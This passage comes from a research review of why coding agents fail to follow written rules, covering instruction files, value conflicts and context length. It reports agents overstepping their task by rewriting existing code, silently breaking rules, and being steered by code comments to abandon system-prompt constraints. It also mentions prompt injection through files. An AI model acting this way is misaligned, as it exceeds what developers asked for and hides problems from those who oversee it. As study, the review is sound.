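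Popular accounts often misreport the study. The researchers gave each agent all its requirements in the first prompt and compared separate runs with different requirements, so they didn't measure whether agents forget or violate constraints as a session grows longer. Trend Reader's *Why AI Agents Quietly Fall Apart on Backend Code* (2026) describes that as the main finding. Other commentary says agents silently discard the rules, which the recalculated scores contradict.

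As in the httpx redirect example, repeating the rule wouldn't help, because an agent that writes faulty PostgreSQL queries is already using PostgreSQL.

### Why some frameworks cost more than others

The choice of framework made a large difference. Averaged over three models, both harnesses and all four levels, agents passed about half of the assertions with Express (51.4%), Koa (50.7%) and Flask (49.3%). They passed 38.4% with aiohttp and 31.7% with Fastify, and did worst with Django (25.4%), FastAPI (24.2%) and Hono (18.5%).

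Dente and colleagues point out that the top three are minimal frameworks whose code shows what happens, whereas Django and FastAPI rely heavily on conventions that the code doesn't show. They suggest a different reason for Hono. It needs an adapter to run on Node.js, the JavaScript platform in the experiment, and examples of that step may be rare in training data.

Unfamiliarity is a plausible explanation for Hono, and it clearly can cause errors, for example with library versions released after a model's training. But it can't explain the whole ranking. Django and FastAPI are very widely used, yet agents did about half as well with them as with Koa. The harness also mattered. Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 63.1% of the assertions for FastAPI in Mini-SWE-Agent but 28.9% in OpenHands, even though the model's training was the same.

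In the earlier library study by Twist and colleagues, models overwhelmingly chose Flask when nobody named a framework. A developer who asks for FastAPI instead will probably get it, but the service may be less likely to work, with an average gap of 25 points between the two frameworks.

### Why all-or-nothing scores fall

Many studies of multiple rules count a response as a success only if it follows every rule. This success rate falls as rules are added, even if the agent follows each one as reliably as before. If an agent follows each rule 95% of the time, and breaking one has no effect on the others, it will follow all of ten rules about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and all of twenty about 36% of the time. To follow all ten 95% of the time, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

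A falling all-or-nothing score therefore isn't enough to show that agents neglect rules when there are more of them. To show that, researchers need to measure how often agents follow individual rules as the number of rules grows.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured both how often models followed each rule and how often they followed all of them. They gave models 500 short Python problems with one to six style rules, such as a description in every function or a limit of 79 characters per line. The models are old and each wrote a single response, but the comparison is clean because the problems stayed the same as rules were added. GPT-4o followed every rule 93% of the time when there was one rule and 68% when there were six, while its compliance with individual rules went from 93% to 94%. If a model follows each of six rules 94% of the time, independently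 of the others, it will follow all six 69% of the time (0.94⁶), so essentially the whole fall comes from having more rules to satisfy at once.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of full compliance fell from 96% with one rule to 1% with all six, a much larger drop than small failure rates would produce by compounding. Most of the drop came from the line limit, which the model followed 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time when all six applied. It still followed the other five rules about 96% of the time on average.

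The line limit may have clashed with another rule, which asked for a copy of the MIT License notice. A model can satisfy both rules by wrapping the notice's long paragraphs, but copying them unchanged breaks the limit. If these two rules clash, the success rate should fall as they appear together more often. With six rules in total, they appear together in one in fifteen sets of two, 40% of sets of four, and every set of six. Claude's success rates for those set sizes were 84%, 48% and 1%, which fit this explanation quite well. If it is right, the failures came from combining these two rules rather than from the number of rules.

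The share of solutions that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as Harada and colleagues added rules, unlike in the constraint decay study. This makes sense because a line limit doesn't change what a program has to do, but a database requirement does.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varied the output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request for short Python problems. It found that settings that were harmless alone could greatly reduce correctness when combined. The effect depended on the model, and the GPT-4.1 models were resistant to it.

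### When each rule suffers too

More recent models do sometimes follow each rule less often as the list grows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on writing tasks with one to twelve constraints. Typical constraints were an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on one letter, and programs checked every constraint.

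Average compliance with each constraint closely followed 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), where k is the number of constraints, which gives 72% for one constraint and 41% for eight. Models satisfied all eight 5.7% of the time. If compliance with each constraint were independent, a 41% rate would predict only 0.08% (0.41⁸). The difference is probably because the average combines strong and weak models, and the strong ones account for most of the successes. For a typical model, breaking one constraint was only weakly related to breaking another.

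The decline was much slower for some models. Claude 4.7 Opus kept 97.7% of its compliance rate with each added constraint, so with eight constraints it would keep about 85% of the rate it had with one. GPT-5.5 did best overall, and its chance of satisfying every constraint fell below half only at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, that chance fell below half at three or fewer.

With each added constraint, compliance fell about twice as much for constraints on structure as for those on word choice. Vasileva argues that models have more trouble with constraints they must track throughout the text than with those that need only a simple yes-or-no decision. A rule about which library to import seems closer to a word choice than a running count, so a long list of constraints might affect it relatively little, but this is a guess because the experiment involved no code.

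Models can handle far more than seven rules if each is simple enough. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, replace particular words in meaningless text. The model could follow about 37 or 38 replacement rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords. The strongest models' performance stayed stable up to a point and then declined more sharply. So there is no single number of rules at which models start to fail, and a limit measured on one type of task shouldn't be applied to another.

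### Coding agents with long lists of rules

Three benchmarks of coding agents give some idea of how often agents follow every rule in practice. For a leading agent from each, the table compares that rate with the one the simple multiplication predicts.

| Source | Model | Average number of checks | Checks passed | All passed, predicted | All passed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 13 per turn | 80.4% | 6% | 12.7% |
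| *ANCHOR* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.6 per task | 69.0% | 3% | 19.0% |
| Ding and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 per task | 85.6% | 0.6% | 28.1% |

All three agents did better than predicted, most likely because lapses cluster. An agent that breaks one rule on a difficult task often breaks several, which leaves more of the other tasks without any lapse. Differences in list length also raise the all-or-nothing scores, since short lists are easier to complete. For coding agents, multiplying the average compliance rate therefore underestimates these scores, though they are still low.

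None of these benchmarks varies the number of rules on the same task, but *ANCHOR* does compare tasks with different constraint loads. Its measure of load counts both the constraints in linked groups and the links between them, such as "reproduce the bug before fixing it". Between the lightest and heaviest loads, the share of tasks in which the agent passed every check fell from 9.4% to 2.7% in Cline, an open-source harness, and from 11.2% to 4.2% in OpenCode. The paper notes that longer lists would lower this all-or-nothing score anyway.

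Compliance with individual constraints did not steadily decline as the linked groups grew from two constraints to five. It stayed between 57% and 65% in Cline and between 60% and 68% in OpenCode. This is only weak evidence that the number of constraints matters little, because a group is only part of the full list of constraints and the tasks differed in other ways. It is consistent with McMillan's finding that a longer instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance with one rule.

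*ANCHOR* reports nearly the reverse of constraint decay. Across 14 combinations of model and harness, adding the constraints raised the share of tasks completed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. But even Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer, broke about three in ten constraints.

The difference probably comes from the kinds of constraints involved. Many of those in *ANCHOR* concern how the agent works, such as which tests to run first or what to report at the end, and an agent can ignore these and still fix the bug. Average compliance was 41.0% for reporting and 50.1% for workflow, compared with 72.4% for dependencies and builds, although that last category is small. A required database is much harder to overlook, because most of the program has to be written to work with it.

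## What wins when a constraint conflicts with the code or with the model's values?

If a developer adds the httpx rule to a project where older files already import requests, the rule conflicts with the existing code. In experiments, current agents nearly always follow the rule anyway. They comply less reliably when a rule requires something insecure or harmful to privacy, because it then conflicts with values that the model's developers instilled in training.

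### When the instruction file contradicts the code

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might tell agents to report progress with `print` while every module used Python's logging library. They then asked Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature that involved four or five such choices, without mentioning conventions. Each of the 16 kinds of choice also appeared with the file's and the code's conventions swapped, so a model's own preference couldn't favour either source overall.

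The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the two in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, and in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. One reply treated the code as at fault, describing the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. In one of these, it replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import it. Such a failure doesn't necessarily mean the program stopped working, since removing a name breaks any test that uses it. But the user had asked only for a new feature, and any other code that relied on the old names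 would have broken too. Codex also put a rule ahead of the task in Dhuri's experiment, adding idempotency keys that the task didn't mention.

In two other experiments, agents also almost always followed a written rule over the existing code. Zhu and colleagues set every existing endpoint in their web application to the opposite of what they wanted. Without a rule, none of 60 runs produced the option they wanted. With a written rule that said it took precedence over the existing code, 59 of 60 did. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

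In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard that contradicted the code on up to ten points. Agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when it required worse practice, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The tasks arrived one at a time, and agents were no more likely to switch to the code's convention in later tasks.

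These rates are much higher than the 59.8% average compliance that Voria and colleagues measured in real commits. Faulty checking scripts may explain part of the gap. The experiments also used short tasks and a few specific rules that directly governed the new code, whereas real instruction files contain many rules on many subjects. *ContextCov* attributes some violations to copying from surrounding code. This probably happens, but the experiments make it unlikely to be the main cause when the rule is specific and the agent has loaded it.

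Even without a rule, the influence of existing code depends on where it is. In some of Zhu and colleagues' runs, the endpoints for one kind of data used one option and the endpoints for another kind used the opposite. Agents adopted an option in 347 of 360 runs when all three endpoints for the data they were working on used it, and in 13 of 360 when only the three endpoints for the other kind of data did. An old `import requests` in a distant module would therefore probably matter less than one in a neighbouring file, though the experiment didn't cover libraries.

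### Why agents might rank the file above the code

Xu and Wu attribute their result to how the two sources reach the model. The instruction file arrives as a user message, so it counts as an instruction, and Claude Code adds a note that the file's contents "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The existing code arrives as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a web page or file to redirect the agent. On this account, an outdated line in AGENTS.md outranks the code it once described as a side effect of that protection.

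If this is right, telling agents to favour the code should reverse the result. Xu and Wu tested this with a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. They added it to the user-level instruction file, which applies to all of a developer's projects.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
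| Choices that followed the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

This is a large effect for one sentence, but only moderate evidence for the explanation. An agent that obeyed the most explicit statement about which source to trust would behave the same way, whether or not it ranked tool output lower. The file also differs from the code in that it contains commands in prose rather than examples, and the agent receives it first. Mohammadi and colleagues found the same preference for the written standard and left open whether authority, form or reading order was responsible.

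Other results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that rank isn't enough by itself. In some runs, they replaced the written rule with a code example of the option they wanted and put it in the task description, so it reached the model in a user message, as a rule would. GPT-6 Sol used the option in all 30 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in only 8 of 30, compared with all 30 when given the written rule. For Sonnet at least, stating explicitly what to do seems to matter as well as the channel the instruction arrives through. A cleaner test would give agents the same sentence as an instruction in some runs and as tool output in others.

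### When the code is the outdated source

Xu and Wu's sentence is useful if the instruction file is out of date, as it was in all 40 projects, but it could be harmful if the code is out of date. For example, when a developer adds the httpx rule to move a project away from requests, most of the existing code still uses requests. The documentation and the code therefore disagree, and an agent following the sentence would keep using requests.

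The experiment by Zhu and colleagues resembles this second situation, because they treated the rule as the newer decision. They therefore wanted the agent to follow the written rule over the code, which is the behaviour Xu and Wu treat as a problem. An agent can't tell which situation it is in from the rule and the code alone, though the project's version history might show whether the rule or the code changed last. A developer could also say in the rule that it applies to new code even though older files use requests. A similar statement of priority worked in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has tested one alongside a general instruction to trust the code.

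Outdated instruction files are common enough for this to matter. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after developers first saved them. In another survey, a checker flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 public projects.

Unlike an outdated convention, an outdated command stops working. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three real instructions that named a file or folder that had since moved. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs in the affected projects with the instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old location.

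| Outdated instruction | Left as it was | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Folder in a procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a code file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The last row is all zeros because none of the bugs required the agent to find that file. In the other two cases, agents usually followed the instruction until it failed, then found the right location, typically within a few steps. They fixed almost every bug whichever version of the instruction they had.

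The test command caused more trouble because its failure was easy to miss. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. But agents had passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and the shell reported that program's success instead of the test command's failure. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests.

The ranking of instructions above tool output can't fully explain these results either. In 20 of Sonnet's runs with the outdated procedure, the bug report named the module that currently contained the faulty function, but Sonnet still searched the old folder in 12 of them. The bug report and the instruction file both reach the model in user messages, so the conflict wasn't between an instruction and tool output.

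Agents never corrected the instruction file, and they mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old location, so the next session would start with the same bad instruction. Mehtiyev and colleagues recommend correcting such a line rather than deleting it. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run with either the outdated test command or no command, and 5.8 with the correct one, although this difference was not clear-cut after correcting for multiple comparisons.

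For conventions, deleting an outdated rule seems more worthwhile. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a standard that required the worse of two practices, the agents never chose the better one. When there was no standard and only the code showed the better practice, they chose it 33% of the time.

### Goal drift

Research on conflicts with a model's values began outside coding. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pushed them towards the other goal without directly instructing them to change.

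The drift score compares each run with a baseline that has no such pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its available budget into shares that suit its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored 0.51–0.93 when their goal was profit and 0.25–0.37 when it was low emissions, so they drifted further from the profit goal than from the emissions goal. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected what the models valued or whether the messages about emissions were more persuasive.

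While designing the experiment, the researchers also noticed that messages worked better when they appealed to qualities developers train models to have, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, than when they bluntly demanded a change. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal, significantly reduced drift for every model.

Those models are now old, and newer ones mostly resist this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the profit goal on models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o mini showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 steps. But several of the newer models continued in the wrong direction when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Across the tests in this environment, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. A coding agent that takes over another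 agent's work could plausibly inherit its lapses in the same way, though this experiment involved no code.

### Rules that oppose security or privacy

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to coding agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in OpenCode, which places AGENTS.md in the system prompt. In each run, the user made 12 requests in random order, each to add functionality to a particular file. AGENTS.md contained a rule that favoured one value over another, and comments in the code gave reasons to break it. These comments ranged from casual tips from a colleague to formal notices. According to one notice, auditors had found a critical privacy problem and the company could face major fines.

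The researchers tested three pairs of values. For each pair, they also reversed the rule and the comments, and tested both versions of the rule without comments. They ran each model ten times per condition. The table shows how often GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the rules when the comments were present.

| Rule in AGENTS.md | Value the comments appealed to | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
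| Send user records without anonymising them | Privacy | Almost always | Often |
| Anonymise user records | Usefulness of the data | Almost never | Almost never |
| Put test passwords in the source code | Security | More often over time | More often over time |
| Keep passwords out of the source code | Convenience | Rarely | Rarely |
| Reuse an earlier login check | Security | Every time by step 9 | Almost never |
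| Check the login again for each operation | Speed | Rarely | Almost never |

The models abandoned rules that opposed security or privacy much more readily than rules that supported them. The clearest case is GPT-5 mini, which was told to reuse an earlier login check. Its violation rate, measured by a second model that looked for deliberate violations, rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because breaking this rule meant adding a call that the instructions explicitly prohibited.

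Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, deliberately broke the rule that records must be anonymised, and in one case told the user that it was exporting them "without anonymization" to preserve data for machine learning. Saebo and colleagues suggest that it may have had less safety training than the other two models. They have no direct evidence of that, but the result shows that not all models prefer privacy.

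Defaults may partly explain the asymmetry for the password rule. The checking program counted a violation whenever the required password was missing, so it didn't distinguish an agent that forgot to add it from one that objected to it. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly omitted passwords even without comments, and the second model didn't classify those omissions as deliberate. The reverse rule is much easier to follow because an agent satisfies it by not adding a password. Saebo and colleagues had no condition without a rule, so we can't tell from their data how often the models would have included a password by default. The rules on anonymisation are a fairer comparison because every call had to set the option to either true or false.

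The comments may also have differed in strength. A warning about fines for exposing personal data is a better reason to break a rule than a complaint about lost accuracy, so a careful human programmer might also break the rule more often in response to the warning.

The rise over time is somewhat easier to interpret than the slope in McMillan's study because the requests came in random order, so harder tasks didn't systematically come later. But an agent that had handled more requests had also read more comments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer session from the effect of more persuasion.

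The findings are also limited in scope. The codebases were small, and the researchers designed the rules to force a choice between two options, whereas a real developer might accept a compromise such as storing test passwords in a separate file. All three value pairs involved security or privacy, so the results don't show whether an agent would abandon a readability rule in the same way, and they offer little evidence about httpx, which conflicts with no obvious value.

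### Why comments can succeed where code fails

The comments in this experiment reached the model as tool output, just like the existing code in Xu and Wu's projects. If models simply ranked instructions above tool output, the comments should not have overridden the rule, especially since the rule was in the system prompt. GPT-5 mini's results are particularly hard to explain this way. In a separate test by Menon and colleagues, it followed the system prompt over a contradictory user message in every run, but when privacy was at stake, comments in a source file led it to break a system prompt rule almost every time.

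GPT-5 mini regularly broke a data rule only when the comments appealed to a value it already favoured, so neither the comments nor the value seems to have been enough alone. It followed the rule to send raw records when there were no comments, and it followed the rule to anonymise them even when the comments opposed privacy. Existing code doesn't appeal to a value in this way. For example, a module that uses logging shows the agent another way of doing things, but gives it no reason to think that `print` would cause harm.

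This suggests that conflicting code does little to stop agents from following a written rule, while a conflicting value from training can do a lot. But the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of pressure. A follow-up test could add comments to Xu and Wu's projects that defend the existing convention for ordinary technical reasons. If agents then followed the code instead of the rule, persuasion would matter more than the value involved.

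The same values don't reliably protect code when no rule or comment raises the issue. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had agents complete missing code in real C and C++ projects that already contained similar code. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where agents built new web applications next to insecure ones.

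When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so they often had the knowledge to avoid it. When asked to explain their choice, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. Telling agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. So a model can abandon an explicit rule to improve security in one project and copy a security flaw in another, depending on what it attends to.

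### Is overriding an unsafe rule a fault?

If a user requires a password to be written in the source code and the agent refuses, the agent has broken an explicit constraint. The refusal therefore counts as a lapse, though it is debatable whether it is also a mistake.

Overriding the constraint is arguably a mistake because the developer may have good reasons the agent can't check. According to AGENTS.md in Saebo and colleagues' experiment, an agreement authorised the use of raw records, and automated tests needed the passwords. The agent couldn't verify the code comments either, and anyone able to change the code could have written them. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. Even a well-meant override could cause problems if the developer's other systems expected the raw data.

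On the other hand, a good engineer wouldn't put passwords in source code just because a document required it, especially after a security reviewer had objected. The comment could also be newer than the rule. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, includes tasks in which a request looks reasonable but a README file or code comment shows that carrying it out would be unsafe. An agent that heeds such evidence does well on *SABER* but could be marked as violating a constraint in Saebo and colleagues' experiment.

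Agents can also be too obedient. In an example from *V³AST-Bench* (2026), another safety benchmark, the user asks an agent to make customer files downloadable without a login. The agent recognises that this would expose sensitive data and considers pausing. *V³AST-Bench* found that harness instructions to keep working can override a decision to stop.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the agent stops to ask the developer about the conflict before acting, because that leaves the decision with someone who can check whether the agreement or the security warning is genuine. Saebo and colleagues counted a refusal as neither compliance nor violation, so their violation rates mostly describe agents that did what the rule prohibited. Breaking a rule silently seems like a fault even if the rule is bad, because the developer can't correct the rule, or a false comment, without knowing it caused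 a problem.

Asking is harder when an agent works unattended, but it can leave the disputed part undone and explain why in its final report. Agents don't do this consistently by default. Codex CLI, for example, said almost nothing about the conflicts in Xu and Wu's projects. When the added sentence was a request for a list of inconsistencies, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Those conflicts were about conventions, so whether a similar request would work as well for unsafe rules is still untested.

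## Why would a habit from training override an instruction the model has read?

The httpx rule doesn't conflict with any obvious value from training, and in experiments agents nearly always follow rules this specific, even when the existing code does something else. If an agent reads the rule and still writes `import requests`, there must be another reason. At least six are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same lapse.

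### When the habit is stronger than the instruction

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that only requests and httpx are possible at the import line. A simple model of the choice is

ln(odds of requests) = d − s

where d is the log-odds of requests when nobody gives an instruction, and s is how far the instruction shifts them towards httpx. If s is 5, the instruction divides the odds of requests by about 148. The table shows what the same shift does to three defaults.

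| Chance of requests without the rule | d | d − s | Chance of requests with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | −4.15 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.40 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.91 | 87% |

The instruction nearly eliminates the weak default but does not override the strongest one. The last two defaults would be hard to tell apart in a small test, since both produce requests almost every time. If this model is right, lapses should be most common where the default is strongest. Nothing in the model makes lapses more likely later in a session, because neither d nor s depends on session length.

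Researchers have studied a similar conflict between what a model has memorised and what its context contains. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) applies this idea to code generation and defines memorised knowledge as the answer a model gives to a question without any context, which is close to this report's definition of a default.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether better-known facts are harder to override. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, answered 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, then answered again after being given a sentence with a different answer. Wikipedia page views served as a rough measure of how often each subject appeared in a model's training data. The odds that a model would switch to the new answer fell by 31–40% with each unit increase in the logarithm of page views. Llama 4 Maverick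 switched for 84.6% of the least-viewed third of subjects and 53.8% of the most-viewed third.

This fits the log-odds model, but only when the language model had already given its own answer. When the contradicting sentence came first, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its answer 98–99% of the time, and popularity made little difference for four of the five models. Coding agents are usually closer to this second case, because the user's rule arrives before the agent has written any code. Percentages this close to 100 can make real differences look small, since a fall from 99% to 97% triples the failures. Still, the result suggests that a strong habit matters most after the model has acted on it once.

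Evidence from coding agents also suggests a fairly modest effect. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, models followed about 72% of rules that oppose a default and about 84% of the rest, so the odds of compliance were about half as high for rules that oppose a default (2.6 to 1 against 5.2 to 1). Under the simple model with a constant shift, a rule that agents satisfy 20% of the time by default should have one-sixteenth the odds of one they satisfy 80% of the time. Averaging over easy and difficult rules shrinks the measured difference, and the labels and judge were imperfect. Even so, many of the failures probably had little to do with a default.

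A clear instruction can also shift the log-odds by more than 5. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a written rule raised the number of runs with the desired option from 0 of 60 to 59 of 60. Even if the true rate without the rule was 5%, about the highest that fits a result of 0 in 60, the shift was about 7. A strong habit alone is therefore a poor explanation for lapses in short tasks with specific rules. It is more plausible if something weakens the instruction.

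Habits don't seem to simply grow stronger as text accumulates, either. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how much models rely on the overall frequency of each token. This reliance was high at the start of a passage, fell rapidly as coherent text accumulated and then levelled off. Larger models generally relied on frequency less. But a preference for common tokens is much cruder than a preference for `requests` in download scripts, so the result is evidence against only the simplest version of the idea that habits strengthen as text accumulates.

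### Agents that can't comply and agents that don't

An agent may fall back on a familiar library because it doesn't know the requested one, such as httpx, well enough. Documentation might then help, but repeating the rule won't. If the agent knows how to use httpx and still doesn't, the problem needs a different fix.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models know different versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one task, models had to fill in a missing function call in code from a real project that used a particular version. Describing the function without naming it improved accuracy by 10–20 percentage points. When the prompt also included the version number, the models tried to adjust their answers to it, but accuracy did not improve further. They seem to have recognized the constraint but not known enough about the version to follow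 it.

When the models chose the wrong function, they tended to choose a common one that exists in most versions, which looks just like reverting to a default. Such a call often runs without an error, so an agent may never get a signal that it should look anything up.

The models in this test had no tools and no extended reasoning. When Cipollone and colleagues turned reasoning on for the PyTorch tasks, scores rose. But accuracy on functions that change between versions still fell behind accuracy on stable ones at the same rate, since more reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned.

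A coding agent can read a library's files, but it has to search for the right thing. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) found that 64–87% of agents' search patterns looked like names in code, while only 16–20% shared a word with the task. Agents mostly checked functions they already remembered, which is a poor way to discover unfamiliar ones.

Even with the right information in the prompt, models often fail for reasons other than habit. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven older models on 270 library changes that came after their training data. Given only a short description of each change, the models at least partly adopted it in 74.64% of their code examples, and only 42.55% of those examples ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. When models failed to adopt a change, they left out the updated function in 42.1% of cases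 and used the old version in 16.4%.

In the httpx case, the agent had already written three working files with httpx, so it could use the library for ordinary requests. The download script may have needed something new, such as saving a large file in pieces. If the agent didn't know how to do that with httpx, it could have returned to its default even if the instruction's influence hadn't weakened over the session. A developer could check by asking for the same script with httpx in a new session.

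Agents sometimes fail to follow instructions they clearly know how to carry out. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, always ran the required checks once researchers pointed out that it had skipped them. The comment in McMillan's experiment, `// @tracked`, is also trivial to write.

### Does a long context weaken the rule?

When a model produces a token, a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. Real models have many sets of weights in each layer, but one set is enough to show how a rule's share can shrink as the context grows. If the weights were equal, a rule of P tokens among t other tokens would get a share of P ÷ (P + t). A 20-token rule would get 2% after 1,000 other tokens and 0.02% after 100,000.

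Models learn to give relevant text more weight. If a model scores each of the rule's *P* tokens *a* points higher than each of the *t* other tokens, the rule's share of the attention is *Peᵃ* ÷ (*Peᵃ* + *t*). For a 20-token rule with *a* = 8, that share is 98% with 1,000 other tokens and 37% with 100,000. The extra weight can therefore offset a lot of dilution, but for any fixed *a*, the rule's share keeps falling as the context grows.

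*@skills* (2026), a paper on how agents load instructions, summarises earlier findings that models use the beginning and end of a long text more reliably than the middle. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that chatbots departed from their initial system prompts within a few rounds of conversation, and attributed this to declining attention.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then measured how much the models' internal states still differed. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, where t is the length of the shared text, so making the text ten times longer reduced the difference to 20–28% of its earlier size. The difference faded at about the same rate whether the prompts were unrelated sentences or differed by one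 word.

Untrained copies of the same networks lost the difference more slowly, so training seems to speed up this loss. When Xiang increased attention to the prompt, the models followed instructions better, though they also tended to repeat the instructions in their output. This is fairly direct evidence that too little attention to the prompt can cause lapses.

It is harder to say how much this matters for coding agents. The largest model tested had about 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading agents, and the text after the prompt was at most about 2,000 tokens long. That text was also ordinary prose, which gave the models no reason to refer back to the prompt, whereas an agent about to import a library has good reason to check a rule about libraries.

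Simple dilution doesn't explain the results from agents very well. The email agent tested by Wang and colleagues always obeyed its instruction until compaction, and McMillan detected no effect from a longer instruction file. In a pilot experiment, Huang and colleagues put contradictory rules in different parts of the prompt. Rules in system prompts, project files and user messages generally prevailed over those in descriptions of tools or skills, and a rule's depth in the prompt did not determine whether it prevailed.

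*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tried to separate the effect of context length from the effect of the number of steps. Nine mostly older models carried out sequences of simple operations, such as updating account balances. Each time the number of operations doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with a shortened one. Shortening the context should have helped if length were the main problem. But it also removed some of the model's own earlier work, which the model may have needed. The experiment also measured correct answers rather than compliance with a standing rule. The result is decent evidence that long contexts aren't the only cause of decline, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

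### How one lapse can lead to another

Everything an agent writes becomes part of its context, so after one lapse the context contains an example of the default along with the rule. If each lapse added 1 to the log-odds of another, a 5% chance of a lapse would rise to 12.5% after one lapse and 28% after two. Files that follow the rule could have the opposite effect, so two sessions with the same rule might diverge because of one early choice.

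*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on models that had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. It replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, which suggests that the length of the history had its own effect.

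Larger models were no less susceptible to their own errors, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. Most current coding agents reason before acting, so their own errors may affect them less.

Two newer papers suggest that the problem persists. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received an incorrect draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle. Even when they judged the draft to be wrong, it often influenced their next attempt. The Nemotron models partly recovered, while gpt-oss-20b continued to do much worse than it did without a draft. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that more than 75% of models' wrong answers to difficult multiple-choice questions repeated a mistake from the context. With one mistake in the context and three wrong options, chance would produce about 33%. The models also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, even an incorrect one.

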